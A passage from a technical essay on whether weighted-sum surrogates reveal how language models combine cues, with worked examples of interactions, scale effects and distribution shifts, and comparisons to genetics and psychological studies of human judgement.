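Such a cue does show up in a measure that O'Donnell calls influence. For outputs of ±1, a cue's influence is the share of inputs for which flipping the cue changes the output, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all subsets that contain the cue. Severity has an influence of ¼ + ¼ = ½, because flipping it changes the choice whenever one drug is more effective and the other is safer, which is the case for half the inputs. If the outputs in the larger-or-smaller example are scaled to ±1, both cues have an influence of 1,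 the highest possible value.

### The same rule on different inputs

These figures all assume that every combination of cues is equally common. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) points out that the coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function, so changing that distribution changes the function's expansion, sometimes drastically.

Suppose a model follows exclusive-or, but each cue is present in 90 per cent of the questions, independently of the other. The average of each cue is then μ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its variance is s² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Following O'Donnell, write each cue as its average plus a deviation, x = μ + z. The product becomes

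x₁x₂ = μ² + μz₁ + μz₂ + z₁z₂

The two middle terms each involve a single cue, and each has a variance of μ²s². The last term is the interaction, with a variance of s⁴. (The minus sign in the exclusive-or rule makes no difference to the variances.) The best linear R² is therefore

2μ² / (2μ² + s²) = 1.28 / 1.64 ≈ 0.78

| Each cue is present in | Best linear R² for exclusive-or |
|---|---|
| 50% of questions | 0 |
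| 70% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

The model follows the same rule in every row. The predictions at 90 per cent show how a weighted sum can do so well.

| Cues present | Share of questions | Output | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | −1 | −0.96 |
| One | 18% | +1 | +0.64 |
| Neither | 1% | −1 | +2.24 |

In this sample, losing a cue almost always means going from two cues to one, which changes the output from −1 to +1. The surrogate therefore assigns a higher output to a missing cue, and when both cues are missing it predicts the wrong choice with great confidence. Only one in a hundred questions lacks both cues, so testing on held-out questions from the same source would not reveal the problem. On a new sample with all four combinations equally common, the surrogate's R² would be −1.69, much worse than always predicting the average.

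Some cancellations persist when the inputs change. In the selection function, severity still has a weight of zero if all three cues are positive 90 per cent of the time. Efficacy and safety then have the same average, so switching from one to the other makes no difference on average. Severity gets a nonzero weight only if those averages differ, for example because the first drug is ahead on safety more often than on efficacy.

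The same calculation applies to graded cues. Suppose a model rates risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common. Each rating has an average of 3 and a variance of 2. With u and v as the deviations from 3,

likelihood × severity = 9 + 3u + 3v + uv

The single-cue terms have a variance of 18 each, and the interaction has a variance of 4, so 36/40, or 90 per cent, of the variance is additive. A surrogate that adds the ratings would fit very well, even though the model multiplies them. Its errors are largest when each rating is either 1 or 5. For example, it predicts −3 when both ratings are 1 and the product is 1, and 21 when both are 5 and the product is 25. If the model multiplied the ratings' deviations from 3 instead, the best linear R² would be zero.

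Correlation between cues also changes how well a linear surrogate fits. In the opening example, the best linear R² is 2/3 when the two cues are independent. If each cue is still +1 half the time but their correlation is r, the best linear R² is 2/(3 − r). A correlation of 0.8 raises it to 0.91, and a correlation of −0.8 lowers it to 0.53. Cues with a strong positive correlation usually take the same value, so their product x₁x₂ is nearly constant and leaves little variance that a linear surrogate can't explain.

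### The same problem in genetics

A trait such as height depends on many genes. Geneticists divide its variation into an additive part, a part due to dominance (interaction between the two copies of one gene) and a part due to epistasis (interaction between different genes). The additive part is usually the largest, and geneticists have long argued over what that implies. According to *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, people have used this finding to argue that epistasis hardly matters. The article objects that the variance due to epistasis depends on how common each gene variant is in the population, while the way the genes act together does not.

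*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* considers whether the additive share is large because genes rarely interact, or because they do interact but most variants are very rare or very common. Its theoretical models predict a high additive share in the second case, much as happens with exclusive-or when the cues are present 90 per cent of the time. In *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) show that formulas built to represent non-additive gene action can also capture most of the genetic variation. They conclude that inferring how genes act from the relative sizes of the variance components is logically flawed.

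Most of the genetic variance in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* is additive, but *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* found that interactions between genes contribute substantially to that additive part. According to the same study, additive variance is still largely sufficient to predict how a population responds to selection. Similarly, a linear surrogate with a high R² can predict a language model's answers to more questions of the same kind well, even if the model doesn't add up cues at all.

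### The choice of scale

Whether cues interact also depends on how the researcher measures the output. A length is its numeral multiplied by the size of its unit. Take the numerals 1 and 100 with the units centimetre and metre:

| | Centimetres | Metres | Effect of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral 1 | 0.01 m | 1 m | +0.99 m |
| Numeral 100 | 1 m | 100 m | +99 m |

In metres, the effect of the unit is a hundred times as large for one numeral as for the other, and the best additive formula has an R² of only 0.68. In base-10 logarithms, the four lengths are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so changing the unit adds 2 for either numeral and there is no interaction. Sasaki and colleagues use logarithms, so if a model converted units perfectly and its margin were proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the quantities, their surrogates would have no interaction to miss.

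Converting log-odds to probabilities causes a similar change. Suppose two cues each add 2 to a model's log-odds, starting from zero. The first cue to appear raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent, and the second raises it to 98 per cent. The cues' effects are additive in log-odds, but each cue's effect on the probability depends on whether the other is present.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked Qwen3-8B whether it is right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms, and put an irrelevant six-sentence story about a walk before the question. The model answered "yes" with a probability of 6 per cent with the original story, and 99.93 per cent after they replaced the sentences with carefully chosen paraphrases. This is a shift of about 10 in log-odds, or about 1.7 per sentence if the six contributed equally. A step of that size would raise the probability by about 39 percentage points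 when it crosses 50 per cent, but by only 0.3 points when it comes last. Six constant effects could therefore describe the shift in log-odds, but a surrogate fitted to the probabilities would need interactions among all six sentences.

The choice is the coarsest scale, because it keeps only the sign of the margin. If a model's margin were the sum of three equally strong cues, its choices would follow the majority rule, and a quarter of their variance would come from an interaction. An interaction in the choices is therefore weak evidence of an interaction in the margins. Exclusive-or is an exception, because no sum of separate contributions from its two cues has the right sign in all four cases. A model whose choices follow this rule must therefore have an interaction in its margin too. More generally, if a cue raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, no order-preserving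 rescaling of the output can remove the interaction.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as Sasaki and colleagues do, can create an interaction between a cue and the number of digits in an answer. In Qwen3 models, most digits and decimal points are separate tokens, so "110.000 cm" has eight tokens and "1.200 m" has six. If a cue adds 1 to the total log-probability of each answer, it adds 0.125 to the average for the longer answer and 0.167 to the average for the shorter one. Nobody has measured whether this matters for their results, but a researcher could check by fitting the same surrogates to the totals.

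### Where the unexplained variance comes from

If a surrogate has an R² of 0.7, interactions between cues are only one possible reason for the unexplained 0.3. The model's output may also depend nonlinearly on a single cue, or on something the researcher never coded. Exact log-probabilities have no sampling noise, so when they are used, these three are the only possible reasons apart from estimation error.

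Sampling answers also adds noise, which lowers a surrogate's R². For reasoning models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler could not read off exact log-odds, so they sampled one answer per prompt. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 30 per cent for half of the prompts and 70 per cent for the other half. The probabilities then have a variance of 0.04, but single answers coded as 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.25. Even a surrogate that predicted every probability exactly would reach an R² of only 0.16. Averaging ten answers per prompt would raise that to about 0.66.

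Estimation error depends mainly on the number of weights. An ordinary regression with 100 weights and 20,000 examples adds only about half a per cent to the unexplained variance on new questions. For the non-reasoning models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler varied lists of ten animals and gave each of 200 animals a separate weight in each position. With about 2,000 weights and 12,000 prompts, an ordinary regression would add about a fifth to the unexplained variance. Their ridge penalty probably reduces this, but some of the unexplained variance still comes from the limited sample.

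An expansion that also works for cues with more than two levels helps separate the other sources. O'Donnell describes one, the Hoeffding or ANOVA decomposition, for cues that vary independently. A single cue's contribution at each level is the average output at that level minus the overall average. A pair's contribution at each combination of levels is the average output for that combination, minus the overall average and the two single-cue contributions. Larger groups follow the same pattern. The contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the output's total variance.

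Suppose a model gives a drug a score of 1 if both its efficacy and its safety are high, and 0 otherwise. Low, medium and high are equally common. The overall average is 1/9. High efficacy raises the average score by 2/9, while low and medium efficacy both lower it by 1/9, and the same is true of safety. These single contributions are curved, because going from low to medium changes nothing and going from medium to high changes the score a lot. Now add a cue that the researcher has not coded, such as the colour of the pill, which moves the score up or down by 0.16 regardless of the ratings. Three surrogates divide the variance as follows:

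| Surrogate | R² | What the increase is due to |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per cue, levels coded −1, 0 and 1 | 0.3 | |
| A separate value for each level of each cue | 0.4 | Curved effects of single cues: 0.1 |
| Saturated model, with a value for every combination of levels | 0.8 | Interactions: 0.4 |
| Not explained by any of them | | Uncoded cue: 0.2 |

The first surrogate leaves 70 per cent of the variance unexplained, and more than half of that is due to interactions. If the researcher had stopped at the first row, they could not have told from the R² of 0.3 where the unexplained variance came from.

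The quantity study allows a rough version of this split. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, replacing the continuous numeral and unit differences with thresholds raised R² from 0.712 to 0.836. Curved effects therefore seem to account for about 0.12, although the cues in that sample may be correlated, which would make curves hard to separate from interactions. The largest feature set reached 0.886, but it adds both new cues and combinations of cues, so the extra 0.05 could come from either. The unexplained 0.11 could come from any of the three sources.

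Whether an effect is a curve or an interaction also depends on which cues the surrogate uses. The model described earlier converts units perfectly and always answers with a margin of +3 or −3. This behavior is a curved effect of a single cue, a step at zero, if the surrogate uses the Quantity Margin, but an interaction if it uses separate numeral and unit cues. If the numeral and unit cues vary independently and uniformly between −1 and +1, the best additive surrogate based on them has an R² of 2/3. Its best curve for each cue is a straight line, so thresholds on the individual cues would not improve the fit, and the missing third is all interaction. A linear surrogate based on the continuous Quantity Margin also has an R² of 2/3, but the third it misses is all curvature.

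Uncoded cues can also hide interactions. If a researcher pooled questions about the larger and the smaller length without coding the wording, the numeral cue would have no effect on average. Even a saturated model of the coded cues would have an R² of zero, and the whole interaction would count as variance from an uncoded cue. A researcher can detect a missing cue by comparing two questions with identical values on every coded cue. If the language model's exact margins clearly differ, some other difference between the texts must be responsible. This test works only if the coding keeps each cue's full value. If it keeps only signs, the discarded sizes may explain the difference.

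## What did the same method teach about human judges?

By the 1950s, psychologists were fitting weighted sums to people's judgements, a method they call policy capturing. In a typical study, a doctor or psychologist rates many cases described by the same list of cues, and a regression estimates how much each cue affects the ratings. As with a language model, the regression is meant to predict the person's own ratings, whether or not they are correct. Researchers soon disagreed about whether a good fit shows that a person really adds up the cues.

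### Two formulas for one set of judgements

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that different-looking formulas can make the same predictions. If a judge's ratings match X + Y, they match √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the two expressions are equal whenever X + Y is not negative. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which calculation the judge performs, if either.

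The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph. By analogy, a paramorphic model reproduces a person's judgements without showing how the person reached them.

Hoffman illustrates the method with two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The best weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with one judge's ratings and at 0.829 with the other's. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how consistent the judges were, so both rated the same people again several days later. The correlation between a judge's two sets of ratings, called reliability, was 0.876 for the first judge and 0.836 for the second.

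Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for random variation in the ratings. The first judge's corrected correlation is about 1.01. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the reliability estimate is imprecise, but the sum probably explained nearly all of this judge's consistent behaviour. The second judge's corrected correlation is 0.907, so the sum left about 18 per cent of the consistent variance unexplained. Curved effects or interactions could account for this remainder.

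Lewis Goldberg, in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), writes that a linear regression can often predict a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability. Such a model can still miss some of the judge's consistent behaviour. If the reliability is 0.8, a perfect model of that behaviour would correlate with the ratings at √0.8, or about 0.89, so a linear model that reached only 0.8 would miss a fifth of the consistent variance. Goldberg accepted that the models predict well but thought it "probably somewhat inappropriate" to use them to explain how clinicians combine cues.

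### Weights that can mislead

Hoffman also proposed a way to compare how much different cues matter to a judge:

relative weight = β × r / R²

Here β is the cue's regression weight when all variables are standardised, r is the cue's correlation with the judgements, and R² is calculated for the whole regression. The relative weights add up to 1.

The formula is meant to prevent us from concluding that a judge used a cue just because the regression gives it a weight. Suppose one cue correlates with the judgements at 0.4, a second doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. The regression gives the first a weight of 0.8 and the second −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second cue could get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. The formula gives the second cue a relative weight of zero because its correlation with the judgements is zero.

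But a judge who subtracts the second cue can produce the same correlations. If the ratings are 0.8 times the first cue minus 0.566 times the second, plus random error, the second cue again has a relative weight of zero, although the judge uses it in every case. The formula gives the same result in both situations. This problem disappears if the cues vary independently.

### A psychologist who described a complex rule

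Another of Hoffman's examples comes from a study in which psychologists rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. One of them, "Psychologist D", described a complicated rule. For example, some scores counted in pairs, and one pair mattered only if both were very high or very low.

Hoffman turned this description into a formula with four single scores and two products of scores, all transformed to give less weight to values near the average. The formula's predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, slightly lower than the 0.91 for an ordinary weighted sum of the scores. D had divided 100 points among the terms of the formula to show their importance, and gave both products more points than their relative weights. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but says that generalising from one person is perhaps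 reckless.

The comparison is also not a good test for interactions. The two products replaced four of the original scores, so the formula lost those scores' separate effects. Its lower correlation shows that this version of D's rule predicts poorly, but D's ratings could still contain interactions. Adding the products to the weighted sum would have been a better test.

### Two stockbrokers and 128 imaginary companies

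The psychologist Yoav Ganzach describes a common argument that novices use simple linear strategies, while experts change the weight of a cue depending on the situation, which psychologists call configural judgement. To look for configural judgement, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) studied radiologists' judgements of whether stomach ulcers were malignant, based on X-ray signs. They used analysis of variance, which splits the variance in judgements into main effects and interactions. Slovic (1968) reports in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* that the radiologists often used signs jointly, but a linear combination still predicted most of the variability in their diagnoses.

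Slovic then used the same technique with two stockbrokers. One, Broker A, chose 11 cues from standard company reports, such as dividend yield, profit margin trend and near-term prospects. Each cue had two levels, which gives 2,048 possible companies. Slovic selected a balanced set of 128, and the brokers rated each from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy). Each broker spent about ten hours on the ratings over three weeks. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32, although Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach.

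| Measure | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to main effects | 72% | 80% |
| Variance due to interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions' share of the total size of effects | 27% | 19% |
| The same share, also counting the main effects of cues that interact | 36% | 85% |

All the rows include only statistically significant effects. The second and third rows describe the same interactions but differ because variance depends on the square of an effect. Broker A's average rating rose by 2.17 points when near-term prospects were good instead of poor, while the largest interaction had an effect of 0.48. The effect of prospects was about 4.5 times as large as that of the interaction, so it accounted for about 20 times as much variance.

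Slovic argues that effect size is the more psychologically meaningful measure. This seems reasonable if the question is how far a cue moves a rating, but variance is more relevant to prediction errors. The last row is harder to defend because it counts a cue's entire main effect as configural, even if that effect changes only slightly from one situation to another.

Some of the interactions may also be due to chance. Eleven cues form 55 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent significance level about three pairs would appear to interact even if none did. Slovic found six significant interactions for Broker A, including one among three cues, and five for Broker B. Two interactions appeared in both brokers with almost the same pattern, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

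A linear model of Broker A's ratings could overlook dividend yield. On average, a high yield raised his rating by only 0.11 points, which was not significant. But yield interacted with the profit margin trend. Slovic's published effects imply that a high yield raised the rating by 0.50 points when margins were falling and lowered it by 0.28 points when they were rising. Broker A explained that a high dividend can compensate for poor prospects, while in a growing company it suggests that too little money is going into growth. He said this after seeing a graph of the interaction, so it may not describe his thinking when he rated the companies.

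Slovic found it noteworthy that several of the cues Broker A had chosen did not significantly affect the broker's ratings. Five cues had no significant main effect, but four of them appear in his significant interactions. Anyone who looked only at a linear model's weights would probably conclude that Broker A ignored those four cues.

### Why weighted sums predict people so well

In many judgement tasks, each cue moves the judgement in the same direction whatever the other cues are. A better school record, for instance, rarely makes an applicant look worse. Yntema and Torgerson (1961) and Dawes and Corrigan (1974) used this property to explain why linear models succeed.

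The calculation is simple for two independent cues, each equally often +1 and −1. Write the judgement as

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

plus a constant. Switching the first cue from −1 to +1 changes the judgement by 2(c₁ + c₁₂x₂). This change can keep the same direction for both values of x₂ only if c₁₂ is no larger than c₁, ignoring signs. The same is true of c₂. The interaction therefore contributes at most as much variance as either cue alone, and the best linear R² is at least 2/3. Any rule of this kind, however it works, gives a correlation of at least 0.82 with a weighted sum. Broker A's use of dividend yield breaks the condition, and so its main effect nearly disappears.

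The guaranteed minimum is lower with more cues. The earlier rule that requires all ten cues never reverses the direction of any cue, but its linear R² is only about 1 per cent.

A linear model can predict a person's judgements well even if its weights are wrong. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.5 and a judge gives the first twice as much weight as the second. An equally weighted sum of the cues would correlate at 0.98 with the judgements. A high correlation is therefore little evidence about the weights, and it may not show that the judge adds the cues either.

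### The objection of weak inference

In *Weak Inference with Linear Models*, Anderson and Shanteau (1977) objected that a high correlation does not test whether a judgement is additive, because a wrong model can correlate almost perfectly with the judgement.

Suppose a judge multiplies two ratings, as in the earlier risk example, but on a scale from 6 to 10. With all 25 combinations equally common, the best sum explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the products, a correlation of 0.99, compared with 90 per cent for ratings from 1 to 5. Yet the judge never adds the ratings, and the sum is clearly wrong about the effect of each one:

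| Second rating | Product when the first rating is 6 | Product when the first rating is 10 | Actual increase | Increase predicted by the best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 60 | 24 | 32 |
| 8 | 48 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 32 |

A better test of additivity is to compare the increases directly. If the judge adds the ratings, the increase is the same in every row, so a graph with one line per row shows parallel lines. If the judge multiplies them, the lines fan out. The fanning is easy to see but barely affects the correlation.

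Parallel lines are not conclusive evidence for adding either. A judge who averages two cues also produces them, because an average is a sum divided by two. If one cue is missing, the effect of the remaining cue doubles under averaging but stays the same in a sum with fixed weights.

Birnbaum (1976) found that people's intuitive predictions were inconsistent with an additive model for this reason, since a cue had less effect when more cues were available. The effect of one cue also became smaller when the other cue was a more valid predictor. The results fit an average with relative weights:

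prediction = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the values the person assigns to the cues, and w₁ and w₂ depend on how valid the cues are. If both weights are 1, raising s₁ by one point raises the prediction by 0.5, but if w₂ is 3, the same change raises it by only 0.25. A study that always showed both cues and never varied their validities could not have detected this difference, because the judgements would have been perfectly additive.

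Defenders of linear models can answer that the models are meant to predict. Hoffman had already written that a model need not resemble anything actually going on inside the judge, and Goldberg similarly separated predictive power from explanation. This answer is enough for forecasting a judge's ratings on similar cases, but the objection still holds if the aim is to find out how the judge combines the cues.

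### The lens model equation

Other psychologists compared the judge's use of cues with the way the same cues relate to the actual outcome. This approach goes back to Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person perceives the world through cues. For example, a forecaster might use air pressure and humidity to predict rainfall. One regression predicts the forecasts from these cues, and another predicts the actual rainfall. The lens model equation connects the two:

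r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) calculated the averages in the following table from 78 papers. Their working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, covers 259 task environments (sets of judgements made under particular conditions) and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average, 2007 version |
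|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement: correlation between the judgements and the actual outcomes | 0.55 |
| R_e | Correlation between the outcomes and their best weighted sum of cues | 0.79 |
| R_s | Correlation between the judgements and their best weighted sum of cues | 0.80 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums | 0.81 |
| C | Correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums | 0.05 |

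The first part of the equation is the accuracy that comes from using cues linearly, and the second is the accuracy that the two weighted sums miss. If C is positive, the judgements tend to be higher than their weighted sum in the same cases where the outcomes are higher than theirs. This can happen because the judgements and outcomes both depend on the same interaction or curved effect, or because the judge uses a valid cue that the researcher left out. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) therefore calls C an unmodelled knowledge component.

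With the average values, the linear part is about 0.51 and the other part is only 0.02. Their sum differs slightly from 0.55 because a product of averages is not the same as an average of products.

It would be a mistake to conclude from a small C that people hardly use cues jointly. Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the cues are independent and equally often +1 and −1. Three judges give the two single cues the same weights as in the outcome, but each has a different interaction:

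| Judge's interaction | R_s | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, as in the outcome | 0.82 | 1 | 1.00 |
| x₁x₃, involving an irrelevant third cue | 0.82 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −x₁x₂, the reverse of the outcome | 0.82 | −1 | 0.33 |

A third of the variance in every judge's answers comes from an interaction, but only the first judge has a positive C. C measures whether the judge's nonlinear use of cues matches the outcome, so it can be zero even when interactions are large.

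Another problem with the average of 0.05 is that many experimental papers did not report C. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases, which they consider reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. The average also combines two kinds of task. C averaged 0.13 when participants had to identify or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied the values. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute this difference to information that the judges used and the regressions lacked.

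They describe R_s as response consistency, but that is accurate only for a judge who uses cues linearly. The three judges in the example are perfectly consistent, yet their R_s is 0.82. A perfectly consistent judge who follows an exclusive-or rule could have an R_s of zero.

Replacing a judge with the weighted sum fitted to the judge's own answers, which psychologists call bootstrapping, can nevertheless improve accuracy. The sum's accuracy is G × R_e, which averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The sum loses whatever knowledge C measures, but on average it gained more by removing random variation. The lost knowledge had some value in at least one case. According to Ganzach (1998), Goldberg found nonlinear accuracy in judgements of psychosis based on scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire.

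### What is different with a language model?

Slovic could not ask the brokers to rate 2,048 companies. They rated 128, so each effect he estimated was a mixture of 16 possible effects, including interactions among many cues, and he had to assume that the more complicated effects were negligible. A language model can answer all 2,048 questions, so a researcher can estimate every interaction separately. The researcher can also ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier answer influences a later one.

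Exact probabilities also remove the random variation that Hoffman had to correct for. Suppose the judge who multiplies two ratings from 6 to 10 gives answers that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4. The interaction estimated from one round of 25 answers would average 2.5 times its standard error, so a researcher could easily miss it. If a language model multiplied the ratings and its log-probability margin equalled the product, the researcher could measure the interaction exactly in one round.

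## How can interactions be found, and how large are they in language models?

Some methods for finding interactions reuse the answers that a researcher has already collected to fit a surrogate. Others need tens of thousands of new answers, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of cues:

| Two-valued cues | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
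| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 91 | 364 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 10¹⁵ |

### Patterns in the errors

The cheapest method is to look at the residuals. A residual is the model's actual margin minus the surrogate's prediction. To check whether two cues interact, a researcher can sort the held-out questions by the levels of both cues and average the residuals in each group. Take the earlier example of a model that compares the numerals when the units match and otherwise picks the length in metres. The best additive surrogate leaves these average residuals:

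| | Units match | Units differ |
|---|---|---|
| Left numeral larger | +1 | −1 |
| Left numeral smaller | −1 | +1 |

Each row and column averages zero because the surrogate has already captured both main effects. The remaining checkerboard pattern is the interaction. In the quantity study, a table like this would show whether the numerals matter more when the units match, as the figures reconstructed earlier suggest. Making this table would require no new answers from the language model.

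A table of average residuals for two cues can miss interactions among three or more. For example, if the rule is "most of three cues are present", a linear model leaves a residual of −½x₁x₂x₃. In a table for any two of these cues, the third is present in half the cases in each cell, so the residuals cancel and every cell averages zero.

The table also understates an interaction when the main effects have partly absorbed it. If a model follows exclusive-or and each cue is present in 90 per cent of questions, the additive surrogate reaches an R² of 0.78, so only 22 per cent of the variance is left to appear as a pattern in the table.

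### Product terms

A researcher can also add the product of each pair of cues to the regression. The gain in held-out R² shows how much the pairs matter overall, and the weights show which pairs matter most. Subtracting each cue's average before multiplying helps, because otherwise the products correlate with the single cues.

With 50 cues there are 1,225 pairwise products. An ordinary regression on 20,000 questions can estimate that many weights, though doing so increases the unexplained variance on new questions by about 7 per cent. Adding all 19,600 three-way products would give the regression more weights than questions, so it would have no unique solution. If the researcher instead tested the pairs one at a time at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 61 of the 1,225 would appear to interact even if none did. The lasso reduces this risk by setting many of the weights to zero,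 and the researcher can check on held-out questions whether the remaining ones improve predictions.

A product term can also miss an interaction between two cues completely. One example is the earlier model that converts units perfectly and always answers with a margin of +3 or −3. If the numeral and unit cues vary independently and evenly around zero, a third of the variance in the margin comes from their interaction, but the product of the two cues explains none of it. Reversing the signs of both cues reverses the model's answer and leaves their product unchanged, so the product and the margin are uncorrelated.

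### A value for every combination

A saturated model would capture that interaction, because it makes no assumption about the interaction's shape. These cues are continuous, so the researcher first sorts each one into ranges. As in the earlier drug example, interactions explain why the saturated model has a higher held-out R² than a surrogate with a separate value for each level of each cue.

The quantity study is small enough for this. Sasaki and colleagues' accuracy grid crosses 12 numerals with 11 units, giving 132 cells of 200 questions each. An additive surrogate for this grid has 22 free values (a constant, 11 for the numerals and 10 for the units). The other 110 describe interactions. Measuring margins instead of accuracy on the same 26,400 questions would show how much of the variation between cells is interaction.

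The number of cells soon becomes too large as inputs get richer. Two drugs with four attributes each, at three levels per attribute, have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. The lookup table in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* had too little data even though it recorded only the differences between the drugs. A saturated model also misses whatever varies within a cell. If one range of the numeral cue covers values from 1 to 2, the language model's response to differences within that range counts as unexplained.

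### Completeness

When a saturated model is impractical, a flexible learning program, commonly boosted trees, can estimate how much of the output is predictable from the cues. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the cues and returns a number. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. If every tree has only one test, each depends on a single cue, so their sum is additive. Trees with two tests in a row can express interactions between pairs of cues. The gain in held-out R² from allowing deeper trees therefore estimates how much interactions contribute.

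Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a ratio for this kind of comparison. They define completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. They calculated it for models of how people value lotteries, play unfamiliar games and make up random sequences. For a surrogate, the ratio becomes

completeness = R²(surrogate) / R²(best possible prediction from the same cues)

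Suppose an additive surrogate has an R² of 0.70. If boosted trees with the same cues reach 0.72, completeness is about 97 per cent, and a better formula would hardly help. The remaining variance must come from cues that the researcher has not coded. If the trees reach 0.95, completeness is only 74 per cent, and the surrogate has the right cues but combines them incorrectly. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, an earlier version of the paper, recommends using completeness to decide whether to look for a better model or new features.

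In practice, the top score of a learning program is used as an estimate of the best possible prediction, and it may be too low. Decision trees have particular trouble with exclusive-or. At each step, a tree-building program usually picks the question that reduces the error most, but under exclusive-or neither cue reduces the error on its own, so the program may not pick either. If it leaves them out, both the surrogate and the estimated ceiling miss the interaction, and completeness looks high.

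A surrogate can also have a high ratio because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) add a second measure, restrictiveness, which depends on how well a model can approximate arbitrary behaviour. If the outputs in the grid of 132 cells were random numbers, an additive surrogate would capture about 16 per cent of the variance (21 of 131 degrees of freedom). A saturated model would capture all of it, so we could learn nothing about the language model from the saturated model's perfect completeness.

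### The same features in a linear and a nonlinear classifier

Fitting a flexible learner can change which features seem important. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used classifiers to predict when a language model would misread figurative language, for example by taking an idiom literally. They tested seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets. The classifiers predicted the models' errors, not their choices, so they are not surrogates in the strict sense.

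The features describe how predictable the input is to the language model. Surprisal is high when a word is improbable, and entropy is high when the model gives many possible next words similar probabilities. The contextual influence score measures how much each word helps predict the following one. The fourth, confidence-weighted surprisal, adds a penalty to surprisal when the model spreads its predictions over many words. Mi and colleagues gave averages and maximums of these features to a logistic regression and a small neural network, then removed the features one at a time. They conclude that the logistic regression relies mainly on surprisal and entropy, and the neural network mainly on contextual influence and entropy.

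Their scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed errors and false alarms. Averaging the published changes over all 35 combinations of language model and dataset gives:

| Feature removed | Change in F1, logistic regression | Change in F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Entropy | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Contextual influence | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Confidence-weighted surprisal | +0.3 | −1.1 |

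The averages support the ranking for the neural network but show no ranking for the logistic regression. One reason is that the logistic regression's F1 was often zero with all features included, so removing a feature could not lower it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this happened on three of the five datasets, where the logistic regression detected no errors. On one of these three datasets, the neural network's F1 was 33.5, and removing contextual influence lowered it by 28.2 points. Surprisal may also look unimportant because confidence-weighted surprisal contains most of the same information.

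Mi and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions that the neural network can use. That is plausible, but a neural network can also fit a curved effect of a single feature, which could also explain the difference. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a third classifier, with a curve for each feature and no interactions.

### All 1,024 versions of a list

If there are no more than about 14 cues, each with two levels, a researcher can query every combination and calculate every interaction exactly. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did this with lists of animals placed before an unrelated question, which asked whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. They drew 20 animals at random from a pool of 2,500 and assigned two to each of ten positions. Choosing one animal per position gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists. For each list, they recorded the exact log-odds of the two answers.

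A short procedure, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, turns these outputs into the coefficients of the expansion described earlier. It goes through the cues one by one. For each cue, it takes every pair of values that differ only in that cue and replaces them with their sum and their difference. At the end it divides everything by the number of combinations. Here it is for the example with numerals and units, where the margins are +2, −2, −2 and −2:

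1. When the units match, the margins are +2 if the left numeral is larger and −2 if it is smaller. Their sum is 0 and their difference is 4. When the units differ, both margins are −2, so the sum is −4 and the difference is 0.
2. The two sums, 0 and −4, have a sum of −4 and a difference of 4. The two differences, 4 and 0, have a sum of 4 and a difference of 4.
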